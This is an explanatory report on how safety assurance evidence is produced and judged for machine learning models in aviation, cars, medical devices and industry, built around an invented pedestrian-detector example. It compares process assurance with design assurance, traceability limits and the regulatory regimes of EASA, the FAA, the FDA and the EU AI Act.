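# Safety assurance of machine learning models: process assurance, design assurance and the evidence for each

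## What has to be shown before a learned model can be called safe

Safety assurance of machine learning models is the part of safety engineering that produces and judges evidence that a model is safe enough for a stated use. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. A training procedure extracts a pattern from many examples, and the model uses that pattern, rather than rules written by a person, to recognise a pedestrian or a tumour. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the early integration of such models into safety-critical systems, whose failures can injure or kill people.

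Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe assurance as "the generation of evidence that ML is sufficiently safe for its intended use". They point out that the owner of a smart camera can delete a blurred photo, but some errors in medical diagnosis or driving cannot be undone. Much of the vocabulary of assurance comes from aviation, where engineers first had to produce such evidence for ordinary software and electronics.

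### A pedestrian detector as the example

Take a car with a camera behind the windscreen. A model receives each image and draws a box around every pedestrian it finds, and ordinary software brakes the car if a box lies in its path. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. Here it is the car driving on towards a person whom the model has missed. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. (The opposite error has a hazard of its own: if the model sees a pedestrian who isn't there, the car may brake hard in front of a lorry.)

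Engineers derive a safety requirement from the hazard and make it definite enough to check. For example, with invented figures, a requirement might say that the model must find 99.9% of pedestrians between 5 and 50 metres ahead, on city streets, by day, in dry weather or rain. Aviation engineers distinguish validation, which checks that the requirement is correct and complete, from verification, which checks that the finished system meets it. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop, so on a fast road a model could pass verification and still find people too late, which would be a failure of validation. Ashmore and colleagues warn that machine learning engineers use "validation" differently, to mean the developers' repeated scoring of a model during training.

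A claim is a statement that someone wants others to accept, such as "the model meets the 99.9% requirement". An artifact is any recorded product of the work, such as a plan, data set, training log or test report. It becomes evidence when somebody uses it to support a claim, and its strength depends on the claim. A report on 10,000 dry-weather images may be strong evidence about dry weather but is no evidence about rain. The safety case is the argument that connects the claims and evidence for the whole system.

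To train a model, an engineer first chooses its type, which fixes the arithmetic but leaves open the values of many numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make that error small. The team then tests the model on images that were not used in training. If the results are too poor, they get more data or change how they train the model.

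Engineers train the model on labelled pictures instead of giving it a definition of a pedestrian, so Ashmore and colleagues treat the data as an encoding of the requirements. If the pictures contain no one in a wheelchair, the model has not been trained to recognise wheelchair users as pedestrians, even if the written requirement includes them.

### Process assurance and design assurance

The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly developed DO-254, the standard guidance for electronic hardware in aircraft. Berthon, Mutuel and Marchand (2020), in *Final Report for System-Level Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware*, follow DO-254 in defining assurance as the result of planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence and evidence "that a product or process satisfies given requirements". A developer can have plenty of evidence about the process and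 very little about the product, or the reverse.

Thornton (2001), in *Review of Pending Guidance and Industry Findings on Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Electronics*, quotes three objectives for process assurance from DO-254. The development processes must comply with the approved plans, the records they produce must comply with the same plans, and the unit submitted for conformance assessment must match those records. Thornton lists the attributes a component needs to satisfy each section of the guidance, and his entry for the section on process assurance and liaison with the certifying authority is "none".

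According to *Process Assurance*, a chapter in a practitioners' book on DO-254, process assurance staff inspect the hardware against its drawings and audit the artifacts to see whether the team followed its processes. They must be independent of the activity they audit but need not belong to a separate organisation, and companies typically use someone from the quality department. Patmos Engineering Services' *DO-254 Introduction* also lists documenting and approving deviations from plans as part of process assurance.

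The process assurance role looks much the same in the neighbouring standards. The current guidance for whole aircraft and their systems is SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). Patmos Engineering Services' *ARP 4754A Introduction*, a summary of the previous edition, describes a process assurance representative who documents deviations and makes sure the team keeps to its plans. Software engineers call this role quality assurance. An article in Communications of the ACM on DO-178B, the predecessor of today's airborne software standard DO-178C, describes a quality assurance function that ensures developers follow the plans and meet the standards.

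"Design assurance" is a looser term. DO-254, *Design Assurance Guidance for Airborne Electronic Hardware*, uses it for the whole activity and lists process assurance as one process within it, alongside planning, design, validation, verification, configuration management (keeping track of versions) and certification liaison. EASA, the European regulator, instead uses "development assurance" in the title of its guidance on DO-254, *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*. *The Why of Development Assurance*, a 2025 paper, describes the aim of development assurance as confidence that developers have sufficiently identified their errors and mitigated or eliminated them.

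Hu and Prakash (2024), in *Open Source Machine Learning Model Safety Assurance for Embedded Edge Systems*, put process assurance and design assurance side by side as the two things on which a model's safety rests, but define neither. Their arrangement is more useful for asking what a given piece of evidence can prove, so this report uses it, with the following definitions. Process assurance is the set of checks, made with some independence, that the team carried out the planned development and assurance activities or dealt properly with any deviation. Design assurance, used here in a narrower sense than in DO-254, is the work of showing that the model itself meets its safety requirements and that the team has found and corrected design errors.

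An early trial of DO-254 at NASA shows design assurance and process assurance in one project. *A Case-Study Application of RTCA DO-254* (Miner, Carreño and colleagues, 2000) describes the design of a fault-tolerant communication link between computers. Its main requirement was that all the healthy computers attached to it should see identical sequences of messages, even after a limited number of parts inside the link had failed. The design was new, so it had no service history, and nothing outside the link could mask a design error within it. The team therefore made mathematical proof the core of the case that the design was right, which is design assurance in the narrow sense. For process assurance, they monitored whether the work followed the approved plans, with an emphasis on keeping the project's controlled records consistent with one another, which an auditor could do well without being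 able to follow the proof.

Process assurance and design assurance cannot replace each other. Suppose the test plan for the pedestrian detector never mentions wheelchairs. The team follows the plan exactly and the audit finds no problems, but nobody knows how the detector behaves when a wheelchair user crosses the road. Or suppose the detector does very well in testing, but the team has since retrained it and can't say which set of weights the test report describes. The test results are good design evidence for the model that was tested, but that may not be the model in the car. The third DO-254 objective is meant to catch this kind of problem.

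For more critical functions, DO-254 calls for verification independent of the designer. This requirement is part of design assurance, although it sounds like an audit rule. It addresses the worry, quoted by Thornton, that designers will check that the hardware performs "as designed, not as required". Developers of a learned model can make a similar mistake. If they draw the test images from the same batch as the training images, they find out how well the model has learned that batch, including any errors in it.

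### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

Aviation engineers adopted development assurance because some products cannot be tested exhaustively. Under DO-254, hardware counts as simple only if tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions, and all other hardware is complex. SAE International's *AIR7209 Development Assurance Principles for Aerospace Vehicles and Systems* (2022) gives products that nobody can fully analyse or test as an example of where a formal development assurance process is needed. The pedestrian detector is far too complex to analyse or test fully. A camera with a million pixels and 24 bits per pixel can produce 2 to the power of 24 million different images, a number with more than seven million digits. Most of these images are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

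For ordinary software and hardware, much of the confidence that testing cannot supply comes from traceability, which means being able to follow a requirement forward to the design element and test that satisfy it, and back again. *Mistake 3*, an article by a consultant, Reeve, on common errors in applying DO-254, says that traceability, if done properly, gives assurance that the design implements every requirement, that every part of the design ties to a requirement, and that the result behaves as required.

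The braking software in the example can have all of this. One requirement is to brake when the nearest pedestrian in the car's path is closer than the stopping distance. A programmer writes a function that computes the stopping distance and compares it with the distance to the pedestrian, and a tester writes cases on either side of the threshold. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the function and then to the test. She can also trace the code back to the requirements. If a line of code has no matching requirement, either somebody forgot to write one down or the program does something nobody asked for.

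The same reviewer cannot identify which of the detector's weights implement the requirement to find people in wheelchairs. There may be several million weights, and training adjusted them all together to reduce one overall error, so any of them may help to recognise wheelchairs, prams and lamp posts alike. Nor can the reviewer trace a single weight back to a requirement of its own, but that does not make the weight superfluous.

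SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which EUROCAE publishes as ER-022, reviews whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems are compatible with the way engineers develop machine learning. A joint committee of the two bodies wrote this "statement of concerns" and summarized its answer in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration. In conventional engineering, people use knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, to make a design that other people can explain and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. Machine learning starts from data and produces a complex design that humans cannot directly understand. The machine develops the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs". In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification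 for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) likewise find that the software standard DO-178C does not fully cover the distinctive features of machine learning.

The weights of a learned model cannot be traced directly to requirements, but much of the chain of traceability survives. People wrote the programs that train and run the model, and both can be traced in the ordinary way. A requirement to recognise wheelchair users can be traced to a requirement on the data, then to a set of training pictures, and separately to a set of test pictures and a score. The missing link is between the training pictures and the weights. For example, if the team photographed all its wheelchair users outside one hospital, the model might learn to recognise the hospital's paving instead. If the test pictures come from the same place, the score will still be excellent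 and the documentation complete, even though the model may fail to recognise wheelchair users elsewhere.

### The claim about explainability

Hu and Prakash write that safety assurance of a model centres on process assurance and design assurance, with supporting artifacts or evidence, and that explainability would be "a critical step in the model assurance pipeline". Explainability is the ability to give people usable information about how a model reached its output, such as a map of the parts of a picture that most affected a detection. In the hospital case, such a map might highlight the paving but not the wheelchair.

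They argue that safety compliance requires traceability, and that the difficulty of explaining a learned model hinders it. They cite a proposed aviation workflow in which this limitation restricts machine learning to less critical systems. By their reasoning, better explanations should restore traceability and allow machine learning to be used in more critical systems.

The paper is a March 2024 preprint sponsored by SiMa.ai, the chip company where both authors work. It proposes validating a model by comparing its output on whole scenes with its output on selected regions, but it reports no trial of this procedure. Its case therefore rests on argument, and the argument has at least one weakness. Traceability connects a requirement to a part of the design and holds for every input the system will receive, whereas a map of influential pixels concerns a single image. The map may show that the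 model used the wheelchair in that image, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't identify the part of the model that meets the wheelchair requirement or show that the model will meet it on other images.

Engineers may also be able to assure a component without understanding its internal workings. Aircraft makers buy commercial microprocessors without seeing the design data, and Berthon and colleagues call such parts black boxes. They report that engineers apply the software standard to the program that runs on the chip and test the program on the chip itself. They think this works because the instruction set, the fixed list of operations the chip offers, entirely determines how software and chip can interact. A pedestrian detector has no such list, so the comparison is limited. But according to the August 2025 slides, the joint committee's draft standard for machine learning also emphasizes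 performance over explanation. Its "performance-based approach" bases safety on performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of a certain amount of error.

Calling explanations a "critical step" could mean that nobody can adequately assure a learned model without them. One sound safety case built only from data, testing and monitoring would refute that. It could also mean, more weakly, that explanations reveal dangerous faults that the other evidence does not, such as the one involving the paving outside the hospital. Supporting this weaker claim requires examples of real faults found this way, and good reason to believe that the explanation showed what the model was actually computing.

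## Finding out which rules apply and how much evidence they demand

The amount of evidence a developer must provide usually depends on how badly a failure could hurt people. Safety engineers grade the worst outcome of the function failing and derive an assurance level from it, which determines how rigorous the evidence must be. Aviation has the most finely graded scheme, and its regulators have gone furthest in working out what evidence a learned model needs.

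### How aviation turns harm into an assurance level

The airborne software standard DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. For large aeroplanes, regulators' guidance (AMC 25.1309 in Europe) sets a maximum average failure rate for each degree of severity.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
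|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 |

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a system that reads airport signs with a deep neural network, a learned model made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Some of the signs mark holding positions, which an aircraft may not cross without the controller's approval because another aircraft may be using the runway beyond.

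Suppose the system only displays the signs to a pilot who can also see them through the windscreen. If it misreads one, the pilot has to look again, and safety engineers may judge the effect minor, which gives Level D. A system that automatically brakes the aircraft when it is about to cross a holding position could, if it failed, jolt the passengers or leave the crew without a protection they have come to rely on. If the engineers judge that effect major, the level is C. For an aircraft that taxis itself and depends on the signs to stay off the runway, *Runway Sign Classifier* gives Level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft. All three aircraft could use the same network, but its developers would have to provide very different evidence for each use.

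Engineers calculate the failure rates in the table mainly from random hardware failures and do not assign software its own rate. Testing could not confirm the Level A figure, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Errors in ordinary software also aren't random, because the program makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. For software, the level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developer must meet and how many of them need an independent check. At Levels A and B, for example, the main requirements must be checked for accuracy and consistency by someone other than their author.

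A learned model complicates this, because it does have an error rate that its developers can measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sign reader misses one sign in 1,000 and the aircraft passes 20 signs per flight hour. It will then miss a sign every 50 hours, 2,000 times as often as the Level C figure allows for a harmful failure. The model can still be acceptable, since most missed signs do no harm. But the pilot or some other part of the system has to keep all but about one in 2,000 misses from causing harm, and somebody needs to show that they will.

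### Certifying a learned model under the existing standards

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, asked whether a developer could get a learned model approved without waiting for new standards. They considered only networks that finish training before entering service. They concluded that approval is possible at Level D, but this conclusion depends on where they put the model in the process.

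DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. In the proposed workflow, engineers write the high-level requirements in ordinary language. They then train a network to meet those requirements, outside the software process, and give the trained network to the software team as the low-level requirements. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, already allows engineers to use an executable model in this role, and a network's arithmetic is definite enough to program. The team writes code that implements the network, runs it on the target computer and tests it against the high-level requirements with normal and abnormal inputs.

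This works because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D. Only nine of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives apply at that level, and none of them requires anyone to look inside the model. The requirements of the hardware standard DO-254 are similarly light at this level, and the system standard ARP4754A treats the component as a black box. So the paper mainly shows that Level D does not require engineers to assure the inside of a network, rather than that they can. This lighter requirement seems reasonable where the worst outcome is minor.

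The low-level requirements begin to apply at Level C. Engineers must then trace them to the requirements above them, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practically impossible for weights. They must also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, a line that no test reaches may be part of a function nobody asked for. But a network's code is little more than a loop that multiplies and adds, and its behaviour depends on the weights. One random image can exercise every line, so full coverage is almost no evidence that the tests were adequate.

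The paper also considers treating the weights as a parameter file, like a configuration table, but this doesn't help because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Testing the network on data sets can satisfy some of the objectives for low-level requirements, but it doesn't solve traceability or coverage.

Only design assurance therefore limits the workflow to Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues find that developers can meet the objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance at any level, because these do not depend on the technology. A team could follow the process perfectly for a Level A network and still be unable to certify it.

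In later work, Sridhar and colleagues stay at Level D and try to automate part of the certification, while *Runway Sign Classifier* moves its system from Level D to Level C. It does so by combining assurance techniques specific to machine learning with architectural mitigation, which means designing the system so that an error in one component does not become an error of the whole system, for instance by having a differently built component check the first. European regulators probably would not give much credit for such an arrangement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 comparison of European and American policy by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA does not let a developer lower the level of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system.

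### Europe's proposed aviation rules

EASA is writing general rules first and intends to apply them to individual products later. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace expected in 2026, is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain. Until then, applicants negotiate special conditions with EASA for each project, using its concept papers as a guide.

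EASA grades systems on two easily confused scales, both called levels. The assurance level, from A to E, measures how much harm a failure could do, and the AI level, from 0 to 3, measures how much the system does without a person. EASA's summary for Asian and Pacific authorities (2026) describes Level 1 as assistance to a human, Level 2 as automatic decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 as operation with little or no human intervention. A sign reader that informs the pilot would be at AI Level 1, and an automatic brake that the pilot supervises would be at Level 2. NPA 2025-07 covers both but not the self-taxiing aircraft at Level 3.

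The central requirement is learning assurance, EASA's name for development assurance adapted to models that learn from data. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues list some of the concept papers' objectives for developers: verifying the quality of the data, testing the model on independent data sets, setting a numerical limit on how much worse it may perform in service, and showing that converting it for the aircraft's computer did not degrade it. EASA organizes this work in a W-shaped process, which adds a learning cycle to the usual sequence of design and verification.

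At first, EASA will accept only models trained offline by supervised learning (from examples labelled with the right answer), and it will not accept learned items at assurance level A or B. EASA also says, in Halldale's article on NPA 2025-07, *Navigating the Runway*, that systems may not keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain them offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

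EASA has begun to address some of these limits. In June 2026 it released proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which would extend the guidance to Level 3, to symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. An anonymous blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that under the proposal EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The argument is that certification has traditionally counted the accidents a system might cause but not those it might prevent. However, a developer would need good evidence of the benefit before being allowed to supply less evidence of safety.

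### The joint standard and the FAA

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic normally rely on shared industry standards, such as DO-178C. The standard for machine learning is meant to be ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International is developing. Its target date was June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The delay is unsurprising, since the first SAE ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments.

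The August 2025 draft covered supervised models that do not learn in service, up to Level C. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a developer must begin with the usual hazard assessment and cannot use the standard if the result is higher than Level C. At Level C or below, the effect of a failure on safety determines which objectives the developer must meet and which artifacts it must produce. A second issue of the standard is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

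The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has doubts about the draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of "the deployed artifact itself". In the terms used here, the FAA fears that it would get too much process assurance and too little design assurance. It wants applicants to write requirements on six characteristics of the trained model, and then show that the deployed system meets them:

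- how closely the output matches the expected output
- how the model behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions
- the error to expect in use
- the statistical confidence in the output
- how far the output moves when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The committee could reply that its draft also sets performance requirements and bases safety on meeting them. Both sides want measured performance, so the dispute may be about how much credit a developer should get for the way the model was made.

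In the meantime, the FAA works case by case through issue papers, which record how an applicant and the agency agreed to settle a novel question. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins used a compact neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is at Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper explaining how such evidence could satisfy its regulations. The agency did not reduce its requirements for the network on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger program.

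The FAA has said little about what it would accept at higher levels. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with less critical functions and separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which does. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's view that learning systems may need new regulations. The FAA's web page *Technical Discipline* (July 2024) states that AI systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", but this follows a remark about systems that keep improving in service and may refer only to them. AIA, the US aerospace trade association, thinks current certification largely suits learned AI. A government-hosted report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific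 to AI. No general FAA rule appears imminent, since the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies on 28 September 2026.

### Cars

Carmakers grade hazards under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers score a hazard for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in the situation where it could arise (up to 4), and for how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (up to 3). The standard's table of levels works out as a sum. A total of 10 gives the highest level, ASIL D, and each point less lowers it by one, down to ASIL A at 7. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. (The letters run the opposite way from aviation's.)

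If the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car fails, the car can hit and kill someone, so severity scores 3. Cars meet pedestrians constantly in cities, so exposure scores 4. With nobody at the wheel to brake, avoidance scores 3, for a total of 10 and ASIL D. If the car had an attentive driver who would nearly always brake in time, avoidance might score 1, for a total of 8 and ASIL B. The lower rating therefore depends on whether drivers stay attentive when they know the car can brake by itself.

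ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that misses a wheelchair user may have no such fault, because it is running the model exactly as trained. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which arise when the intended function isn't good enough for some situation on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards for AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the model, the quality and completeness of data, testing, and the evidence for an assurance argument. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, requires a complete safety case but doesn't prescribe how to build the vehicle. None of the four is a law, although carmakers can write them into their contracts with suppliers.

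### Medical devices and industrial machinery

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and uses a separate test to decide how much software documentation to ask for. Under its 2023 guidance on device software, a manufacturer should supply "enhanced" documentation if a failure could probably cause death or serious injury without any protective measures in place. For software that marks possible tumours on a scan, the manufacturer would need to add the detailed software design and reports of tests on the software's separate parts.

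In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for devices that use AI. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model, how they developed it, where the data came from and how well the device performs for different groups of patients, and that they include a plan for monitoring the device in use. It also recommends that they tell users the device's inputs, outputs and limits. Under separate guidance, manufacturers can agree planned changes to a model with the FDA in advance. FDA guidance is not binding, whether draft or final, but manufacturers must by law show that a device is safe and effective, and they must comply with the regulation on quality management.

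Industrial engineers use IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels and attaches failure rates to each, as aviation does. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers the use of AI in functional safety and sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers systems that engineers can assure with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are insufficient, but engineers can identify other methods that give the necessary properties. For Class III, no such methods are known. A camera-based model that stops a press when it sees a hand would probably be in Class II at best. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain them.

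### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these regimes and the only general law. It sets a single threshold rather than several levels, so every system classed as high-risk must meet the same requirements. The provider must run a risk management process and a quality management system, control the quality of the data, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must keep logs and allow people to oversee it. The technical documentation must cover the design, the origin and labelling of the training data, and the performance measures, and include signed and dated test reports.

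An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The Act applies to aircraft and cars only through their own legislation. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account, which is one reason EASA wrote NPA 2025-07. The Act therefore does not directly require documentation from a European maker of pedestrian detectors, but the maker should expect similar requirements in future vehicle rules.

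| Regime | Process evidence | Design evidence | Explanation | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposals | Traceable records of data, training and changes | Data quality, performance, generalisation, robustness | For engineers and auditors, and for users | Not yet; special conditions bind individual projects |
| FAA | Existing standards, plus an account of data and training | Six characteristics of the deployed model | No separate item among the six | Airworthiness rules bind; the method is agreed case by case |
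| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Objectives scaled to the level, up to C | Performance at set thresholds, kept after conversion | Human factors are outside its scope | No |
| Cars: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Safety plans, reviews and assessments | Fault analysis, road scenarios, data and test results | Depends on the manufacturer's safety argument | No |
| FDA | Quality system and software records | Validation, including by patient group | Inputs, outputs and limits, for users | Law and quality regulation yes; guidance no |
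| Industry: IEC 61508, TR 5469 | Safety lifecycle records | Failure analysis, properties of the model, tests | A risk factor to consider | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk and quality management, logs, documentation | Data quality, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Enough for users to interpret the output | Yes, from December 2027 and August 2028 |

The regimes differ most over explanation, partly because they require it for different purposes. A pilot needs to know why a warning has sounded to decide whether to act on it. EASA calls this operational explainability, and even a system known to be safe could need it. Engineers and auditors need what EASA calls development explainability to justify the model's behaviour, and Hu and Prakash consider this kind critical to assurance. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can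 understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. EASA is less strict. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects additional safety measures where full insight into a model is not achievable. The FAA agreed on a method for Collins's network, and the evidence listed for it includes no explanation technique. This is evidence that a learned model can be adequately assured without explanations, but the case covers only Level D, where a failure does little harm.

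## Planning the work and proving that the plan was followed

Engineers usually draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V. On the left arm, they work down from the requirements for the whole system to the design of each part. They build the parts at the bottom, then work up the right arm, testing first the parts and then the assembled system against the requirements. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA draws the model's development as a W, adding an extra V for data and learning, and keeps the single V for the rest of the system. In the W, the team works down from the model's requirements through the data to training, then up to a test of the trained model. The team then works down again to put the model on its target computer, and up through further tests to the model's requirements.

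### The steps of the W and their records

EASA wrote the process for aviation, but the steps fit the pedestrian detector just as well.

| Step | What the team does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides how it will meet each objective | Plan for learning assurance |
| Requirements | Sets requirements for the model, its operating conditions and its data, and has experts review them | Requirements, preliminary architecture, reviews |
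| Data management | Collects, labels and cleans pictures, and divides them into training, validation and test sets | Sources, labelling rules, cleaning steps, contents of each set |
| Learning management | Chooses the type of model, loss function, starting weights and training computers, and sets target scores | Description of the model, training requirements |
| Training | Trains candidate models and compares them on the validation set | Error curves, validation scores, any later changes to the model |
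| Learning verification | Tests the chosen model on the test set and under disturbances | Test results, analysis of errors, description of the final model |
| Implementation | Converts the model and programs it for the target computer | Conversion steps, tools, permitted differences |
| Verification of the converted model | Repeats the tests on the converted version | Test results, with an explanation of any difference |
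| Final checks | Confirms that the data and tests covered everything they should, then verifies the requirements on the full system | Coverage analyses, justified discrepancies |

The test in the middle of the W helps the team find where an error arose. If the team tested only the version in the car, it could not easily tell whether a missed pedestrian was due to poor training or a bad conversion.

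In practice, the team doesn't move straight along the letter, because after a disappointing test it goes back to collect more pictures or change the training. EASA warns that going back may invalidate the test set. The team now knows which test pictures the model got wrong, and a model adjusted with those in mind will probably score better on them than on pictures nobody has seen. The team may then need a new, independent test set, so an auditor has good reason to ask how often it has used the current one.

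Some decisions made during development create new requirements, which engineers call derived requirements. For example, the labelling team might decide to ignore any pedestrian less than 20 pixels tall because the labels would be unreliable. As a result, the model may never learn to detect people far down the road. EASA wants evidence that the team has passed every derived requirement to the safety engineers, who can work out how far away a 20-pixel pedestrian is and whether the car could still stop.

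*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, 2025) describes the W as applicable only to supervised learning, with some initial ideas for other kinds of learning.

The published guides also differ a good deal in the activities they require. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared at least seven of them, including EASA's, with the objectives then planned for the joint EUROCAE and SAE standard. Only three covered more than half of the objectives. A team could therefore follow a respected guide in full and still have a lot of work left to meet the new standard.

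### What an auditor needs to find

An auditor can hold a team only to what it wrote down beforehand. If the team writes only that it will "clean the data" in its learning assurance plan, the plan is easy to follow and gives the auditor nothing to check. A more useful plan would state the rule for removing a picture and name the person who approves removals.

Software teams already keep every version of their code. For a learned model, EASA extends this to the collected data, the three data sets behind the final model, and all the tools that transformed the data. Teams also need to keep every version of the weights. They can identify each file by its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. If a single weight changes, so does the hash, so a team can easily check that the file in the car is the one identified in the test report.

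EASA asks for the training log to include curves of the loss and the error during training, along with scores on the validation set. If the curves show the error still falling on the training pictures while it rises on the validation pictures, the model has begun to memorise its examples. The log should also identify the training code, the version of the data, the settings and the seed (the number from which the program generates its random choices), so that a reviewer can trace the weights to their origin.

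EASA also wants evidence that the training is reproducible. In the strict sense, this means that a second run with the same inputs gives exactly the same weights. Hu and Prakash point out that a graphics processor's results can depend on the order in which it executes parallel calculations. The usual cause is rounding. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different answer from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Over thousands of training steps, such differences can grow and produce different weights. Developers can force a fixed order, but this makes training slower.

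In the looser sense of reproducibility, repeated runs may give different weights as long as the models perform about equally well. EASA seems to mainly mean this sense, since it links reproducibility to choosing a type of model that doesn't vary too much with its training data. Looser reproducibility is better evidence that the training method is sound, but strict reproducibility is more useful to an auditor, who can use it to confirm that these data produced these weights.

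When something changes, the change record should show which evidence the team has to produce again. EASA has worked this out for several kinds of change to an approved model. Moving the model to a new computer mainly reopens the objectives for implementation. Redeveloping it with a newer version of the training software reopens all fifteen objectives from the description of the model to its tests, although it looks like a smaller change. Programmers can often limit retesting to the parts of a program that a change affects. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, think that this is impossible for a learned model and that engineers must revalidate the whole model after any retraining.

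EASA asks for some independence in process assurance, but the people who manage the test images need to be independent too. If developers can open the test set at any time, the records may show one official test when the model has in effect been tested thirty times.

With so many records to keep, a team may collect them only because a standard lists them. In *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims*, Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues (2020) start from possible errors instead. They map the artifacts of a machine learning project and the information that flows between them, look for points where a hazardous error could enter, and propose controls.

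### An audit of the pedestrian detector

In this invented example, an auditor traces one released version of the detector back to its data. She computes the hash of the model file in a car and finds the same hash in the release record, which also identifies the trained model that the team converted into that file. That model's training log records the code version, the seed and the data set, which is data set 9. The list for data set 9 records the source and labeller of every picture.

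She then compares data set 9 with the archived data set 8 and finds that 1,900 pictures have disappeared. The only explanation in the change record is "outliers removed". An engineer had written a short program to find blurred pictures and had run it on his own laptop. Nobody can find the program now. Under EASA's guidance this is already a fault in the process, because the team should have kept the program under version control and should be able to reproduce every operation on the data. The auditor opens a problem report, which stays open until someone deals with the fault.

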